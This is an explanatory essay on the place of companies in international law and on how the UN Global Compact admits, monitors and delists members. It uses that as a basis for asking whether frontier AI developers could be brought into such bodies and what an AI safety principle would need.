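# AI Companies in International Governance: How Bodies Made for States Can Involve Frontier Developers

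## What companies can and cannot be in international law

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. States set down most of its detailed rules in treaties, which only states and the organisations they create, such as the United Nations, can join. This is awkward for artificial intelligence, because companies build the most capable systems. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek could not join a treaty on AI, and its duties would apply to them only through the laws of the countries that did.

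International bodies have worked with companies for decades. They collect promises from companies, invite them to meetings, admit them as members, give a few of them voting seats on boards, and sign contracts with them. Most of these arrangements come from older industries such as mining, medicines and telecommunications. Whether they would suit AI developers depends partly on what the developers would do in these bodies, and partly on the law, which limits what anyone can offer them.

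### Treaties and soft law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law, according to the copy from the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO, *Vienna Convention on law of treaties*, 2010). A document's title makes no difference. A "charter" or "protocol" is a treaty if it meets those conditions, but an agreement between a company and a ministry is not, even if it is headed "treaty".

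Signing a treaty often does not make a state a party to it, because states commonly make their consent final through a separate formal act, ratification. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the Convention as largely a written version of customary law (the rules that bind states through settled practice), and so arguably binding on every state, including those that have not ratified it.

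The 1969 Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, and a second Vienna convention, of 1986, covers treaties that international organisations join. No equivalent convention covers treaties that companies join. A treaty party is therefore a state or international organisation that has accepted a treaty as binding and for which the treaty is in force. Under Article 3 of the 1969 Convention, agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" keep whatever legal force they have, even though the Convention does not apply to them. A company benefits from this only if it counts as such a subject.

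Soft law consists of international commitments and standards that governments or others write down and expect people to follow, but that are not legally binding. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are a standard example. Nothing in international law stops a company from signing such a text, which is why so many arrangements between companies and international bodies are based on soft law.

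Soft law can also place very light demands on companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025), a review essay on AI and international law, discusses the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024. The resolution calls on governments to avoid AI systems that unduly endanger human rights, but extends this to "other stakeholders" only "where applicable". It also encourages the private sector to obey the international and domestic law that already applies to it. Chesterman attributes this partly to the structure of organisations like the UN, which are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies and often vehemently opposed to it.

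### Legal personality

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law and to act on them, for example by bringing a claim. States have it simply because they are states. *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, is the leading authority on who else can have it. The General Assembly requested the opinion after several UN agents were harmed on duty, asking whether the UN itself could demand compensation from the state responsible.

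The UN Charter did not settle the point, so the judges reasoned from what states had set the organisation up to do. They observed that the subjects of a legal system need not be alike in nature or in the extent of their rights, and that the needs of the community shape them. Under the Charter, states had given the UN its own organs and tasks, promised to assist it and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The UN was also already concluding conventions in its own name. The judges concluded, in the text that Open Casebook's *International organizations* reproduces, that the UN is an "international person", meaning that it can hold international rights and duties and can bring claims to defend its rights. It is not a state, and still less a "super-State". Unlike a state, which has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, an organisation has those that go with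 its purposes and functions.

The International Court of Justice held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself. It also held, by eleven votes to four, that the UN could claim on behalf of the victim, even against a state that was not a UN member.

The opinion does not reserve legal personality for a fixed list of entities, so no principle bars a company from having some. But the UN got its personality because states had given it public tasks that it could not otherwise perform. The judges noted that the UN could hardly function if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act jointly on every claim. No group of states has given OpenAI or Alibaba tasks of that sort. On this reasoning, a company has only as much personality as states give it in a particular treaty or contract.

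### Why a contract with a state is not a treaty

A company can make a binding agreement with a government. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice rejected the United Kingdom's argument that one such agreement was also a treaty.

The agreement came out of a dispute before the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1932 Iran cancelled an oil concession, a licence to extract oil, in which a British company had an interest. Britain took the matter to the League's Council, which appointed a rapporteur. The company and the Iranian government signed a new concession in April 1933, and Iran's parliament ratified it. The rapporteur then sent the text to the Council and declared the dispute between the two governments settled. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain sued.

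Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties it entered into after September 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract between Iran and the company and a treaty between Iran and Britain. The judges disagreed, calling it "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain had not signed it, and it created no obligations between the two governments. The League's involvement did not make it a treaty either. Britain had only been exercising diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up the case of one of its nationals, and filing the contract in the Council's records did not change its legal status. The court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the nationalisation was lawful.

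An AI developer might sign an agreement with a government at a summit, with an international organisation hosting the ceremony and archiving a copy. On the 1952 reasoning, the agreement would bind the developer and the government if they meant it to be binding, but it would create no obligations between governments.

### The international rights that companies do have

The oil company could not bring its own case in 1951, because only states can sue in the International Court of Justice. Many later treaties between states let an investor from one member state bring a claim directly against another before an international tribunal, a process called investor-state arbitration. The Energy Charter Treaty allows this, as did the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to the law and policy site Just Security, this makes companies independent of both their home state and the state where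 they invest. But companies are still not parties to these treaties, and states can amend or end them without the companies' vote.

A contract can have a similar effect, as a dispute over Libyan oil showed. TransLex, a University of Cologne database, summarises the award in *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977). Between 1955 and 1968, Libya granted fourteen concessions to two American oil companies. The contracts provided for arbitration and came to include a stabilisation clause, under which later changes to the petroleum regulations could not alter the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Libya nationalised 51 per cent of the companies' interests in 1973 and the rest in 1974, then declined to name an arbitrator. As the contracts allowed, the President of the International Court of Justice appointed a French law professor,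 René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator.

Dupuy held that international law governed the contracts together with the principles of Libyan law. This meant only that, for interpreting and performing the contract, a private party "has specific international capacities". It did not make the companies equivalent to states or the contracts equivalent to treaties. He then found that the right to nationalise, which he thought unquestionable, did not release Libya from promises it had made to particular companies. Making such promises was itself a use of sovereignty, so Libya could not invoke sovereignty to escape them.

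This award carries less authority than the two rulings from The Hague. Dupuy decided the case alone, and Libya took no part in the proceedings, although he did consider a memorandum setting out its objections. The two sides settled later in 1977. Libya agreed to supply $152 million worth of crude oil over fifteen months, and the companies agreed to end the arbitration.

Scholars still disagree about the status of multinational companies in international law. Alsudais (2026) describes three possibilities in *Beyond the State Centric Binary*. Companies might be objects of international law, which reaches them only through states; partial subjects, with rights that states grant for a particular context such as investment arbitration; or participants, which count because of the role they actually play. Alsudais's proposed reform would recognise them as "secondary limited subjects" and presume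 that they have obligations unless they can show otherwise.

Present law looks most like the partial-subject view, but companies' rights are much better developed than their duties. An AI developer that builds a data centre abroad may have treaty rights against the host government, while its duties come almost entirely from national and EU law.

### Positions short of being a party

Companies can still hold a range of lesser positions, and states decide who gets them. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, argues that private actors take part in international bodies only when states let them, and stay only as long as states want them. Daugirdas cites an estimate that 56 per cent of international organisations offered private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 per cent did two decades later. In that estimate, private actors include charities, foundations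 and scientific bodies as well as companies, and even a seat at the back of the room counts as access.

The table sets out seven positions. The terms vary from body to body, so each line gives the usual case.

| Position | What the company gains | What it owes | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee of a standard | Early notice of what governments expect | Nothing enforceable, unless a state turns the standard into law | Nobody, since it never joined |
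| Maker of a pledge | Public credit, and often a say in the wording | What it promised, sometimes with a yearly report | Whoever keeps the list of signatories; the company can also withdraw |
| Invited speaker | A hearing in front of governments | Respect for the rules of the meeting | The host, by not inviting it again |
| Member without a vote | Documents, regular access and a part in technical work | Fees and compliance with the body's rules | The body, under rules that its voting members control |
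| Board member with a vote | A share in decisions, including decisions about money | Loyalty to the body's purpose and disclosure of conflicts of interest | The board, or the group that fills the seat |
| Audited member | A certificate or good standing that customers may demand | Fees, access for auditors and repair of the faults they find | The association, by suspension or expulsion |
| Contractor | Rights that it can enforce before a court or tribunal | Performance, payment and reports, as the contract requires | The other party, on grounds in the contract |

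A company can hold several of these roles at once. Companies that join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for business, make pledges and must report every year. Those that explore the deep seabed for minerals do so as contractors of an international authority.

The right-hand column matters as much as the others because states do use their power to control private actors' access. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, behind only the United States, and nearly all its money went to projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries responded by leading a push for formal rules on how the organisation deals with private actors. Daugirdas finds the same pattern in accounting. A private board wrote financial reporting standards that more than a hundred countries had adopted by 2010, but growing criticism forced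 it to accept a monitoring board under state control.

Governments also differ in their attitudes. Countries of the global south have been more reluctant to give private actors a role, and organisations with more democratic members tend to be more open to them. Authoritarian governments may still make an exception for business. China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to join international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held over 30 per cent of the leadership posts in the technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. That year, its crackdown on digital platforms reduced the value of Chinese technology companies by about a trillion dollars.

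AI developers have experienced this as well. In early March 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the limits the company placed on the use of its AI. Daugirdas takes the episode as evidence that even a deregulating government does not intend to leave policy to companies. Chesterman is much less confident that states have more power than AI companies, but the two accounts are compatible on the narrower question of who gets into an international body.

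### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This definition excludes companies that make only specialised models, such as weather models, and companies of any size that only build products on another company's model. How close counts as "near" is a matter of judgement, and the group's membership changes as models improve.

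In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also train large general-purpose models in the United States. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (Z.ai), ByteDance and Tencent. Their best models are some months behind the American ones. Nearly all these companies therefore have the United States or China as their home state, meaning the state where a company is incorporated or run and which can regulate it directly. An arrangement that either government opposed would have trouble keeping its members.

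Each position in the table raises two questions: whether a frontier developer could hold it, and whether holding it would change what the company does. The first is largely a question of law and politics. The second requires evidence about conduct, which is harder to find. Daugirdas remarks that it is easier to show that private actors are present in global governance than to show that they affect it. The effect of membership on the companies themselves is no easier to measure.

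## How the UN Global Compact admits, monitors and removes companies

The UN Global Compact began in 2000 as an initiative of the UN Secretary-General. Its members make pledges on ten principles covering human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report on those pledges every year. These pledges are soft law, and the Compact's heaviest sanction is delisting, or removing a company from its public list of participants.

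The UN Global Compact (2026) reported more than 25,000 members in November 2026. Its *Compact Journal* reported more than 23,000 companies in over 160 countries at the end of 2025, nearly double the number five years earlier. Few participants are American. The US network had about 1,130 members at that point, according to Sustainability Online's *More than 170 companies joined the UN Global Compact Network USA*.

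### How a company joins

According to the UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook*, a company applies through an online form. It enters its ownership, sector, country, revenue and number of employees, uploads proof of registration, and names its chief executive, a main contact and someone to receive invoices. The website then generates a letter of commitment, addressed to the UN Secretary-General, for the company to sign. In the letter, the company commits to implementing the ten principles, acting to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (its 2030 targets on issues such as poverty, health and climate) and filing an annual report.

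An applicant does not have to show that it already follows the principles. The Compact accepts companies that are only starting on this work, and it excludes four groups:

- companies under UN sanctions;
- companies on the UN's list of ineligible vendors for ethical reasons;
- companies that earn revenue from producing, selling or transferring anti-personnel landmines or cluster bombs;
- companies that earn revenue from producing or manufacturing tobacco.

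These rules would probably not keep out any frontier AI developer. The weapons exclusion covers only landmines and cluster bombs, so other military contracts do not disqualify a developer. The sanctions exclusion concerns UN sanctions, so a Chinese developer under American trade restrictions could still apply.

The rules for corporate groups matter more, because several AI developers belong to one. A parent company's commitment covers all its subsidiaries and offices, whether or not the Compact's directory lists them separately. A subsidiary can also join when its parent has not. If Alphabet joined, its commitment would cover Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but Google DeepMind could join without committing the rest of Alphabet. A subsidiary can join even when the exclusions on weapons or tobacco keep its parent out, as long as it does not make the excluded products itself. However, no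 subsidiary can join if its group earns more than 5 per cent of its revenue from producing tobacco.

Every company pays an annual fee, which rises with its revenue. The money goes to the Foundation for the Global Compact, a non-profit in New York that raises funds for the Compact and provides some of its staff. A company has 120 days to pay an invoice, after which the Compact may delist it. The Compact has a financial reason to keep large companies, since it loses their fees if it removes them.

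### Which AI companies belong

The Compact's online directory, *Company Information*, gives each participant's joining date and status. "Active" participants are up to date with their reports, while "non-communicating" ones have usually missed a deadline. Microsoft's page showed it as active in November 2026. The table gives the known entries for AI companies, with the date of each listing because the status can change.

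| Company | Joined | Status | Date of listing | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8 November 2006 | Active | November 2026 | 31 July 2027 |
| Baidu | 17 October 2008 | Active | July 2026 | 31 July 2027 |
| Meta | 17 September 2021 | Non-communicating | 30 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 (missed) |
| Nvidia | 1 June 2022 | Active | 2026 | 31 July 2027 |
| Alibaba | By February 2022 | Unclear after July 2024 | – | – |

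Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the UN Global Compact long before anyone had built a large language model, so they did not join in response to concerns about today's AI. The Compact classes Baidu under software and consumer digital services. Nvidia is mainly a supplier to AI developers, and the Compact classes it as a semiconductor company.

Alibaba was taking part in the UN Global Compact in mid-2024, but its current status is harder to establish. The Compact's entry for a small Singapore company names Alibaba Group as its parent and shows reports from the parent in February 2022, December 2023 and July 2024.

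A directory search for Google returned no entry. Google may still be connected with the Compact, because a parent company's commitment can cover a subsidiary that has no page of its own. The missing entry also does not show that Google refused to join. It is unclear whether Amazon, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Zhipu belong.

### The yearly report

The Compact monitors its members mainly through the Communication on Progress, a report that every participating company must file each year. According to the Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide*, companies submit it through an online platform between 1 April and 31 July. The chief executive signs a statement of continued support, and the company then completes a questionnaire, uploads an existing sustainability report, or does both. The Compact strongly prefers the questionnaire.

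The questionnaire covers governance, human rights, labour, the environment and anti-corruption. Companies must answer every mandatory question but have considerable freedom in how they answer. On human rights and labour, some topics are compulsory, and the company can choose from zero to six more that it considers "material", meaning important enough to report on. Detailed questions on water, biodiversity, air pollution and the reuse of materials appear only if the company marks those topics as material. When a question asks for a number, the company has to give one only if it selects "known".

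Companies' answers receive "no scoring or ranking", according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* page. The finished report appears on the company's public profile within a few minutes, so Compact staff have no time to check it first. The directory carries a notice that participants, not the Compact, are responsible for what they publish there.

The Compact relies on outsiders to check companies' reports. Investors, customers, governments and campaigners can look up any published report and compare it with what they know of the company. However, companies that joined in the second half of 2025 could file their 2026 report in a private mode, which keeps it off the public site, so outsiders cannot check it.

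Companies filed 11,529 reports in 2025, according to the UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. That is about half the number of companies in the Compact at the end of the year. Some companies could follow the rules without filing in 2025, because subsidiaries that join under a parent can rely on the parent's report, and companies that joined late in the year had their first deadline in July 2026.

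The report also matters more to companies that publish no other report of this kind, as is the case for 42 per cent of the small and medium-sized participants in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Microsoft and Meta already produce long sustainability reports for other audiences, so their reports to the Compact may add little to what is already public.

### What happens when a company does not report

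Removal for not reporting follows a fixed calendar and requires no complaint or judgment of the company's conduct. A company that has not filed its report by 31 July becomes non-communicating on 1 August, and its public profile shows this. It can become active again by filing a complete report by 31 December. If it does not, the Compact delists it on 1 January and gives "failure to communicate progress" as the reason.

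A company loses very little during the five months in between. According to the UN Global Compact's *What does 'Non-communicating' status mean?*, it cannot sign up for the Compact's training programmes or peer learning groups, use its online academy or attend some of its events. Companies already in a programme can continue with it.

Thousands of participants are on the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* list each summer. There were 4,923 on 23 August 2026, 4,786 a week later and 4,715 by 3 September. The number probably fell because some participants filed their reports late.

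Meta was on the list on both August dates and had been on it before. It joined the UN Global Compact in September 2021, and on its *Our Impact* page it describes joining as an important step in its commitment to human rights, labour, the environment and anti-corruption. An older UN Global Compact directory page shows reports from Meta dated September 2022 and December 2023, and then lists the company as non-communicating, with a report due on 5 August 2024. In autumn 2025 the UN Global Compact again listed Meta as non-communicating, this time for the 31 July 2025 deadline.

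Meta has therefore missed the summer deadline three years in a row. If the Compact applied its own calendar, Meta must have filed late in both 2024 and 2025, because otherwise it would have been delisted the following January. The latest dated record, from 30 August 2026, lists Meta as non-communicating. Meta would become active again if it filed a report by 31 December 2026. Otherwise, the Compact is due to delist it on 1 January 2027.

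Meta appears to have had information to disclose. Its *Human rights report* for 2025, published in August 2026, names the UN Global Compact and Meta's own sustainability report among the channels through which the company reports every year. The Compact accepts a sustainability report in place of the questionnaire, so Meta could probably have met the deadline by uploading that report and signing. Missing it suggests the deadline is not a high priority for Meta, and the light penalty may be part of the reason.

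The Compact does expel members that fail to report, at least smaller ones. Microsoft's Slovenian subsidiary joined separately from its parent in January 2009. The Compact now lists it as expelled for failing to report, with a report due in January 2014. Microsoft itself has remained a member.

Delisting for this reason has long been common. The Compact had removed 1,005 companies for not reporting by October 2009, less than two years after it began such removals, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. By June 2026 its *Delisted Participants* list had 20,671 names, nearly as many as its current membership. That total covers every reason for leaving, including mergers, unpaid fees and voluntary withdrawal, so it overstates how often the Compact removes participants as a punishment.

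A delisted company loses its formal roles in the Compact and the right to use the Compact's name and logo, and may forfeit fees it has already paid. Its name stays on the Compact's website with the reason for its removal. To return, the company has to pay any outstanding fees, file a report and send the Secretary-General a new letter from its chief executive explaining why the Compact removed it and what the company has done since. The Compact also carries out a due diligence review. Under its 2024 reporting policy, the Compact does not publish the report filed with such an application, so outsiders cannot check it as they could an ordinary report.

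### Complaints of abuse

The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, covers companies that file every report on time but still violate the principles. It opens with a disclaimer that the Compact lacks the "mandate or resources" to monitor or measure participants' performance, and later adds that the Compact "does not aspire to become a compliance based initiative". The stated purpose of the complaints procedure is to help companies improve.

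Anyone can write to the Compact's office alleging "systematic or egregious" abuse of its aims and principles. The office rejects complaints that are frivolous on their face, though it still tells the company about them as a courtesy. For other complaints, it asks the company to send written comments directly to the complainant, copy the office, and keep the office informed of any action it takes on the problem.

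The office can then mediate or ask one of the Compact's country networks to help. It can refer the matter to the UN agency responsible for the principle in question, or to the Compact's board, whose business members the policy singles out for their expertise. It can also tell the parties about outside procedures, such as the complaints system of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The office takes no part in legal claims between the parties.

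Delisting is the last resort, and the policy sets three conditions for it:

1. The office must consult the board.
2. The abuse must meet the Compact's criteria for "systematic or egregious".
3. An authorised representative of the company must have admitted the abuse, or a competent court or other body must have made a finding of guilt.

The third condition is the most demanding. The Compact does not investigate, so it depends on the company's admission or another body's finding of guilt. A company that settles a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing would not meet the condition, however strong the evidence against it. Under the same condition, the office should not open a formal case itself without such an admission or finding, though it can still raise a concern with a company informally.

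Another, broader passage in the policy lets the office remove a company if, after this process or a review of the matter and the company's responses, it considers that keeping the company on the list would damage the Compact's reputation and integrity. This passage does not repeat the requirement for an admission or a verdict, so on its own it could justify removing a company that denies everything. However, the Compact's handbook for applicants treats damage to reputation as an additional condition, which applies only after an admission or a finding of guilt in court. On that reading, the office could not use this passage to remove a company without one or the other.

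The Compact can deal more easily with a company that ignores a complaint. The company has two months to begin a dialogue. In 2009, the Compact's board shortened this period from three months. After the two months, the office may mark the company as non-communicating, and if it keeps that status for a year, the handbook provides for delisting. The company can avoid this by taking part in the dialogue, even if it rejects the complaint entirely.

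The policy also asks everyone involved not to comment publicly until they have resolved the matter, or until there is an admission or a finding of guilt. This may make companies more willing to talk. But the Compact relies on public scrutiny to check its members' reports, and it is asking the complainant, who may know the most about the company, to stay silent.

Rejoining the Compact takes longer for companies that left over abuse than for those that only failed to report. The Compact generally recommends that they wait at least three years before reapplying, and then checks whether they have fixed the problem. The same wait applies to companies that withdrew because they could not keep their commitments, so a company cannot avoid it by resigning first.

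For an AI developer, the outcome would depend largely on the subject of the complaint. If a trade union alleged that a developer's contractors were using forced labour to label training data, the complaint would clearly fall under the labour principles, and a court could rule on it, although that might take years. If a group of scientists alleged that the developer had released a dangerous model after inadequate testing, they would first have to connect the complaint to one of the ten principles, none of which deals specifically with AI safety. Unless the developer admitted the abuse, they would then need a ruling from a court or other body with power over the release, and in many countries no law sets a standard for testing such models. The developer could answer their letter, deny the allegation, file its yearly report and remain an active participant.

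## Whether the Global Compact changes conduct, and what an AI version would need

A company can follow all the UN Global Compact's rules without treating its workers or the environment any better. Several groups of researchers have studied whether joining changes what companies do. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things, from written policies to pollution.

### The bluewashing study

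Critics accuse some members of "bluewashing", or using the good name of the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract from a poor record. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this with data from 2000 to 2010 on 2,950 publicly traded American companies, only 42 of which were members.

Berliner and Prakash measured conduct with ratings from KLD, a firm that assessed companies for investors. KLD counted a company's strengths and concerns separately. Environmental strengths included recycling and pollution-prevention programmes, which could earn a point even if they achieved little. Concerns included hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major labour controversies in the supply chain. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns correlated with companies' actual pollution, while the strengths did not. They therefore treated strengths as cheap to gain and concerns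 as expensive to fix.

They compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how ratings changed over the same years at companies that stayed out. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns, which means they were adopting more policies and programmes while their serious problems grew. In one version of the analysis, the gain in strengths disappeared and only the rise in concerns remained.

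Companies with more concerns were also more likely to join, so Berliner and Prakash compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit. They also estimated the effect of membership using only the differences in membership that they could predict from how many other companies in the same sector had joined, on the theory that companies copy their peers. Both checks showed the same pattern. A third check found no sign that analysts looked harder for concerns at member companies.

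Membership may not have caused the rise in concerns. Matching on size and profit cannot identify a company that joins because it expects a scandal. A wave of criticism aimed at a whole sector could also lead its companies to join and increase concerns about them, which would undermine the check based on peers. The evidence that members failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that joining made them worse.

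Berliner and Prakash warn that their results may not hold for smaller companies or those outside the United States, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are large US companies like the ones they studied. Most of the study's data predates 2009, when the Compact began to tighten its reporting deadlines.

### Studies that find an improvement

Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, counted harmful incidents instead of using ratings. Their data covered companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 and came from RepRisk, which searches news, regulatory and commercial documents for reports of environmental, social and governance problems. Privately held companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but companies listed on a stock market did not.

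Kosdrosky (2017), in *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility*, describes an earlier version of this research covering 6,420 companies that had joined. It put the reduction for privately held companies at 6.3 per cent per month. Listed companies with well-known consumer brands did better than other listed companies. Li and Wu's explanation is that managers of listed companies have to justify the cost of good conduct to shareholders, which is easier if customers would punish bad conduct. They also tested whether the kind of company that chose to join could explain the result, and concluded that it could not.

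Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent are all listed, which puts them in the group that generally did not improve. Some have brands that almost everyone knows, so the exception might apply to them. But customers can only punish conduct they find out about, and they would rarely learn that a developer had cut short its tests of a new model.

The most favourable result for large listed companies comes from Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (2021), which found that Global Compact members were more likely than non-members to answer allegations against them. Thrall used records from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-governmental organisation that asks companies to answer such allegations and publishes the answers. The records covered 1,515 requests made between 2004 and 2018 to companies on the Forbes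 list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Members answered about 88 per cent of requests and non-members about 67 per cent. After allowing for differences between companies and years, Thrall's most cautious estimate of the gap was 14.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 5.2 to 24.0.

Thrall checked whether members had simply faced allegations that were easier to answer. In 81 complaints that each named at least four companies, so that members and non-members faced the same allegation, members were still more likely to answer. Thrall suggests that the UN's name makes a public answer less risky, because the company can present the problem as a lapse from an otherwise good record.

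An answer can matter, as it did when the jeweller Tiffany replied in 2005 that its imports of Burmese gemstones were legal. The reply drew campaigners' attention, and two days later the company said it would stop the imports. But a company can also answer by denying everything, and Thrall did not measure whether the problems were fixed.

Thrall argues that the pattern is the opposite of what bluewashing would produce, which seems too strong. Writing a public reply costs much less than cleaning up a supply chain, and Thrall found that members often mentioned their UN connection even when it was irrelevant to the allegation, as a company that wanted to hide behind the UN's name might. Thrall's results are therefore compatible with those of Berliner and Prakash: members do more of what is cheap or moderately costly, but there is little sign that large listed members do more of what is expensive.

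### Companies that join were different already

The simplest way to test the Compact is to compare members with non-members at a single point in time. EcoVadis (2019), which sells sustainability ratings, did this and reported that companies committed to the ten principles performed significantly better. Such a comparison suffers from selection bias, because companies choose whether to join and those that already have good policies may find it easier. Members would then score better even if the Compact had no effect.

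A Radboud University thesis, *United Nations Global Compact: Practice what you sign?* (2025), shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It examines large American and European companies in the S&P 500 and STOXX Europe 600 from 2019 to 2023, using their scores on environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures that correspond to the ten principles. Members scored higher than non-members, but non-members improved faster. Companies that changed their membership status during the period scored modestly better after committing to the Compact, mainly on human rights and labour.

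The last of these results is the most informative because it compares companies with their own past. But a company whose new management takes social responsibility seriously may join the Compact and improve its conduct in the same year, in which case the change in management, not membership, would explain the improvement.

Companies also join for reasons unrelated to the principles. In April 2019, membership became a key criterion for inclusion in the S&P 500 ESG Index, a list of companies that many investment funds follow. *My Club Runneth Over*, by Elliott and Ko, found that eligible American companies then became more likely to join the Compact and stay in it, compared with companies based elsewhere. The period that the Radboud thesis covers began at the same time, so some companies may have joined and raised their scores to please investors.

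### The defence that the Compact is for learning

John Ruggie, the political scientist who helped design the Compact, replied to its critics in 2002 that it was never meant to be a binding code with independent monitoring. Its core was a "learning forum", where companies would submit case studies of what they had done and discuss them with the UN, trade unions and campaigners until they agreed on what good practice was. Ruggie hoped that good practices would then "drive out bad ones" through dialogue, openness and competition. Georg Kell, who ran the Compact for its first fifteen years, said in 2010 that it kept the entry barrier low on purpose, so that companies with serious problems could join and improve.

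*United Nations Global Compact: Third world way*, an undated article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that low entry requirements attract many members, which gives the Compact standing to set rules. It also argues that a company that commits itself on paper at least exposes itself to scrutiny.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the Compact does not punish anyone. It explains why the Compact admits companies with poor records, and why excluding them might be a mistake. It also fits Thrall's results, because a company that answers its critics in public is taking part in the kind of dialogue Ruggie wanted.

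It is a much weaker answer to the evidence on conduct. Ruggie expected learning to change what companies do. Berliner and Prakash tested this in the United States, where the Compact had an active local network in which companies could learn from each other, and found that members' serious problems did not decline. A critic writing on an LSE blog argues that after two decades the Compact had also failed to build the shared understanding that discussion was supposed to produce. Scrutiny also depends on information, and Berliner and Prakash noted that the Compact's website did not show complaints against members or their outcomes.

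The defence also assumes that companies behave badly because they do not know better. That may be true of a small manufacturer with no human rights staff. A frontier AI developer usually knows more about its models than anyone outside, and is more likely to forgo another month of testing because a rival might release first than because it does not know better. A forum could still help developers share testing methods, but it would not remove the pressure to release before rivals. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar problem. Studies that Berliner and Prakash review found that its members did little extra until it introduced outside monitoring in 2005, after which they polluted less than non-members.

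### Which text could support an AI principle

The Compact did not invent its principles. It took them from four texts that governments had already agreed:

- the Universal Declaration of Human Rights;
- the International Labour Organization's Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work;
- the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development;
- the UN Convention against Corruption.

The Compact began with nine principles. It added the tenth, on corruption, in 2004, a year after governments adopted the anti-corruption convention but before the convention entered into force in December 2005.

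Of the four texts behind the Global Compact's principles, only the UN Convention against Corruption is a treaty. The other three are declarations, so an AI principle could be adopted without an AI treaty. Its source text would not have to be detailed or addressed to companies. Under the Rio Declaration, states are to apply a precautionary approach where there is a threat of serious environmental damage, and the Compact turned this into a principle that businesses should support such an approach. An AI principle would need to be based on a statement on frontier safety that has broad support among governments.

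The Global Digital Compact is the obvious candidate for an AI version. It is separate from the UN Global Compact. Governments adopted it at a UN summit in September 2024 as a framework for digital cooperation and AI governance. According to the UN Global Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator*, it calls on technology companies and developers to respect human rights online, prevent and take responsibility for abuses, and give victims access to an effective remedy.

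This wording would add little, because the UN Global Compact's first two principles already cover human rights. A lawyer could argue that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life. But the call to respect human rights does not require a developer to test for that capability before release, or to tell anyone if it finds it. Just before governments adopted the text, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) also asked for more clarity about companies' responsibilities and the consequences of failing to meet them.

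Two other texts come closer. The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, which all UN members accepted without a vote, encourages testing AI systems for risks before they are deployed. However, it is mainly about using AI for development and asks little of companies. The Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in Britain in November 2023, deals directly with frontier AI. It says developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including through testing. Only 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it, although these included the United States and China.

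A principle could be based on both texts, with the resolution providing broad support and the declaration providing the content. It would be easier to defend if the General Assembly first adopted the Bletchley wording on developers, but that may be difficult. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reports that governments at the 2024 summit had no appetite for ambitious new AI institutions and "even less money" for them. Chesterman also considers the main gap in global AI governance to be the lack of agreed red lines, especially on AI that people could not control or contain.

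### What the Compact already does on AI

As of 2026, the UN Global Compact offers its members advice on AI, mainly through the Responsible AI Navigator, a web page of courses and guides for companies that develop, buy or use AI. Five free online courses cover an introduction to AI and human rights, responsible adoption, AI's energy use, responsible investment, and generative AI's effect on sustainable business. The page also links to guidance from other bodies, including OECD advice on due diligence for AI, which means finding and reducing the harm that a company's AI may cause.

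Most of this would be more useful to a bank or a retailer choosing an AI product than to a company training a frontier model. The page opens with the pressure on businesses to adopt AI, and none of the five courses is about testing a new model for dangerous capabilities or deciding whether to release it. This makes sense, since very few of the Compact's members train frontier models.

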